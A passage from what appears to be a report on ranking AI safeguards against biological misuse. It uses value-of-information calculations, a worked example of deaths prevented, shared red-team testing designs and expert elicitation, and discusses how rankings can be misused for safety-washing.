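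Despite the last conclusion, a developer may still be able to rank safeguards against biological misuse. Applying a threshold for expected harm requires the number of attempts and the deaths per success, but these can cancel out when a developer compares two safeguards.

### Finding the measurement that could change the order

When the ranking of two safeguards is uncertain, the developer can gather better evidence. The most uncertain parameter isn't necessarily the best one to measure, because it may affect both safeguards equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Decision analysts compare possible measurements by calculating the value of information, which is how much better the decision would be on average if the decision maker knew a parameter before choosing.

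Suppose AI adds 800 expected deaths a year. Safeguard A prevents about 80% of the added deaths caused by individuals but only 10% of those caused by organised groups. Safeguard B prevents about 40% of both. If individuals cause half of the added deaths, A prevents 360 a year and B prevents 320, so the developer would choose A. The table shows what the developer would gain by learning each uncertain parameter exactly. Each parameter's possible values are equally likely, and the parameters are independent.

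| Parameter | Possible values | Chance that the choice changes | Average extra deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths added by AI per year | 160 or 1,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Share caused by individuals | 20%, 50% or 80% | 1 in 3 | 43 |
| Share of individuals' harm that A prevents | 75%, 80% or 85% | 0 | 0 |
| Share of all added harm that B prevents | 30%, 40% or 50% | 1 in 3 | 13 |

The number of added deaths is the most uncertain parameter, but learning it can't change which safeguard ranks higher. The developer might still need it to decide whether either safeguard is worth its cost. Learning the share of added deaths caused by individuals and learning B's effectiveness are equally likely to change the choice, but learning the share is worth about three times as much. If individuals cause only 20% of the added deaths, A prevents 192 and B prevents 320, so switching from A to B prevents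 128 more. If B prevents 50% of the harm, switching prevents 40 more.

A real study would help less than perfect knowledge. If a study identified the correct share 80% of the time and each wrong value 10% of the time, using its result would prevent 26 extra deaths a year on average, compared with 43 under perfect knowledge.

Murray and colleagues instead measured how much each of four factors contributes to the uncertainty in total risk, and found that their contributions were similar. This kind of analysis can help evaluators decide where new benchmarks would narrow the risk estimates most, but identifying which measurement could change a choice between two safeguards requires a calculation that includes both.

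The share of risk from each class of attacker looks like a good candidate for further research on the worm survey's release policies, since respondents expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Halstead and Righetti calculated which attackers accounted for the expected damage, and the results differed substantially between their own estimates, the experts' and the superforecasters', especially in the AI scenario.

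If the ranking depends on two bypass probabilities, the developer can have the same testers attack both safeguards. An unusually skilled team would then raise both bypass rates, so its skill would distort the comparison less than if each safeguard had its own team. Half of the testers should start with each safeguard, because what they learn from one may help them with the other.

Organisers can also ask experts in advance how a study's possible results would change their estimates. Parry and colleagues did this for laboratory trials and outbreak risk. For a ranking, they might ask, "If half of the testers got past safeguard A, which safeguard would you prefer?" If no plausible result would change any expert's ranking, the developer should spend the money on something else.

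### Is a rough ranking better than none?

A developer choosing between two safeguards has to rank them, with or without an expert panel. Halstead and Righetti think order-of-magnitude estimates can guide such decisions. Murray and colleagues add that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop rigorous safety practices. They hope that publishing rough numbers will let others correct them.

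Critics can reply that a ranking may give authority to an existing preference. With panel 2's answers, a company that wanted A could cite the median and the majority of experts, and a company that wanted B could cite the mean, without either misreporting anything. A ranking can also convey more false confidence than a number, because "A beats B" leaves out the range that would accompany the number. Some respondents to the worm survey suspected that red-teaming requirements can be "safety-washing".

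A ranking also depends on which safeguards are compared. A company could rank two cheap safeguards that remove 10% and 5% of the risk, leave out a stricter one that would remove more than either, and truthfully announce that it adopted the better of the two.

These are good reasons to distrust a ranking if its organisers chose the candidates or the pooling rule after seeing the answers. The objections are weaker if the organisers published the candidates, the pooling rule and the margin for a tie in advance, then released every expert's answers for both safeguards. A ranking made this way seems better than an unexamined preference, even if the estimates behind it are rough. If the organisers can't meet these conditions, the developer should say that it chose on cost or convenience instead of citing the panel.
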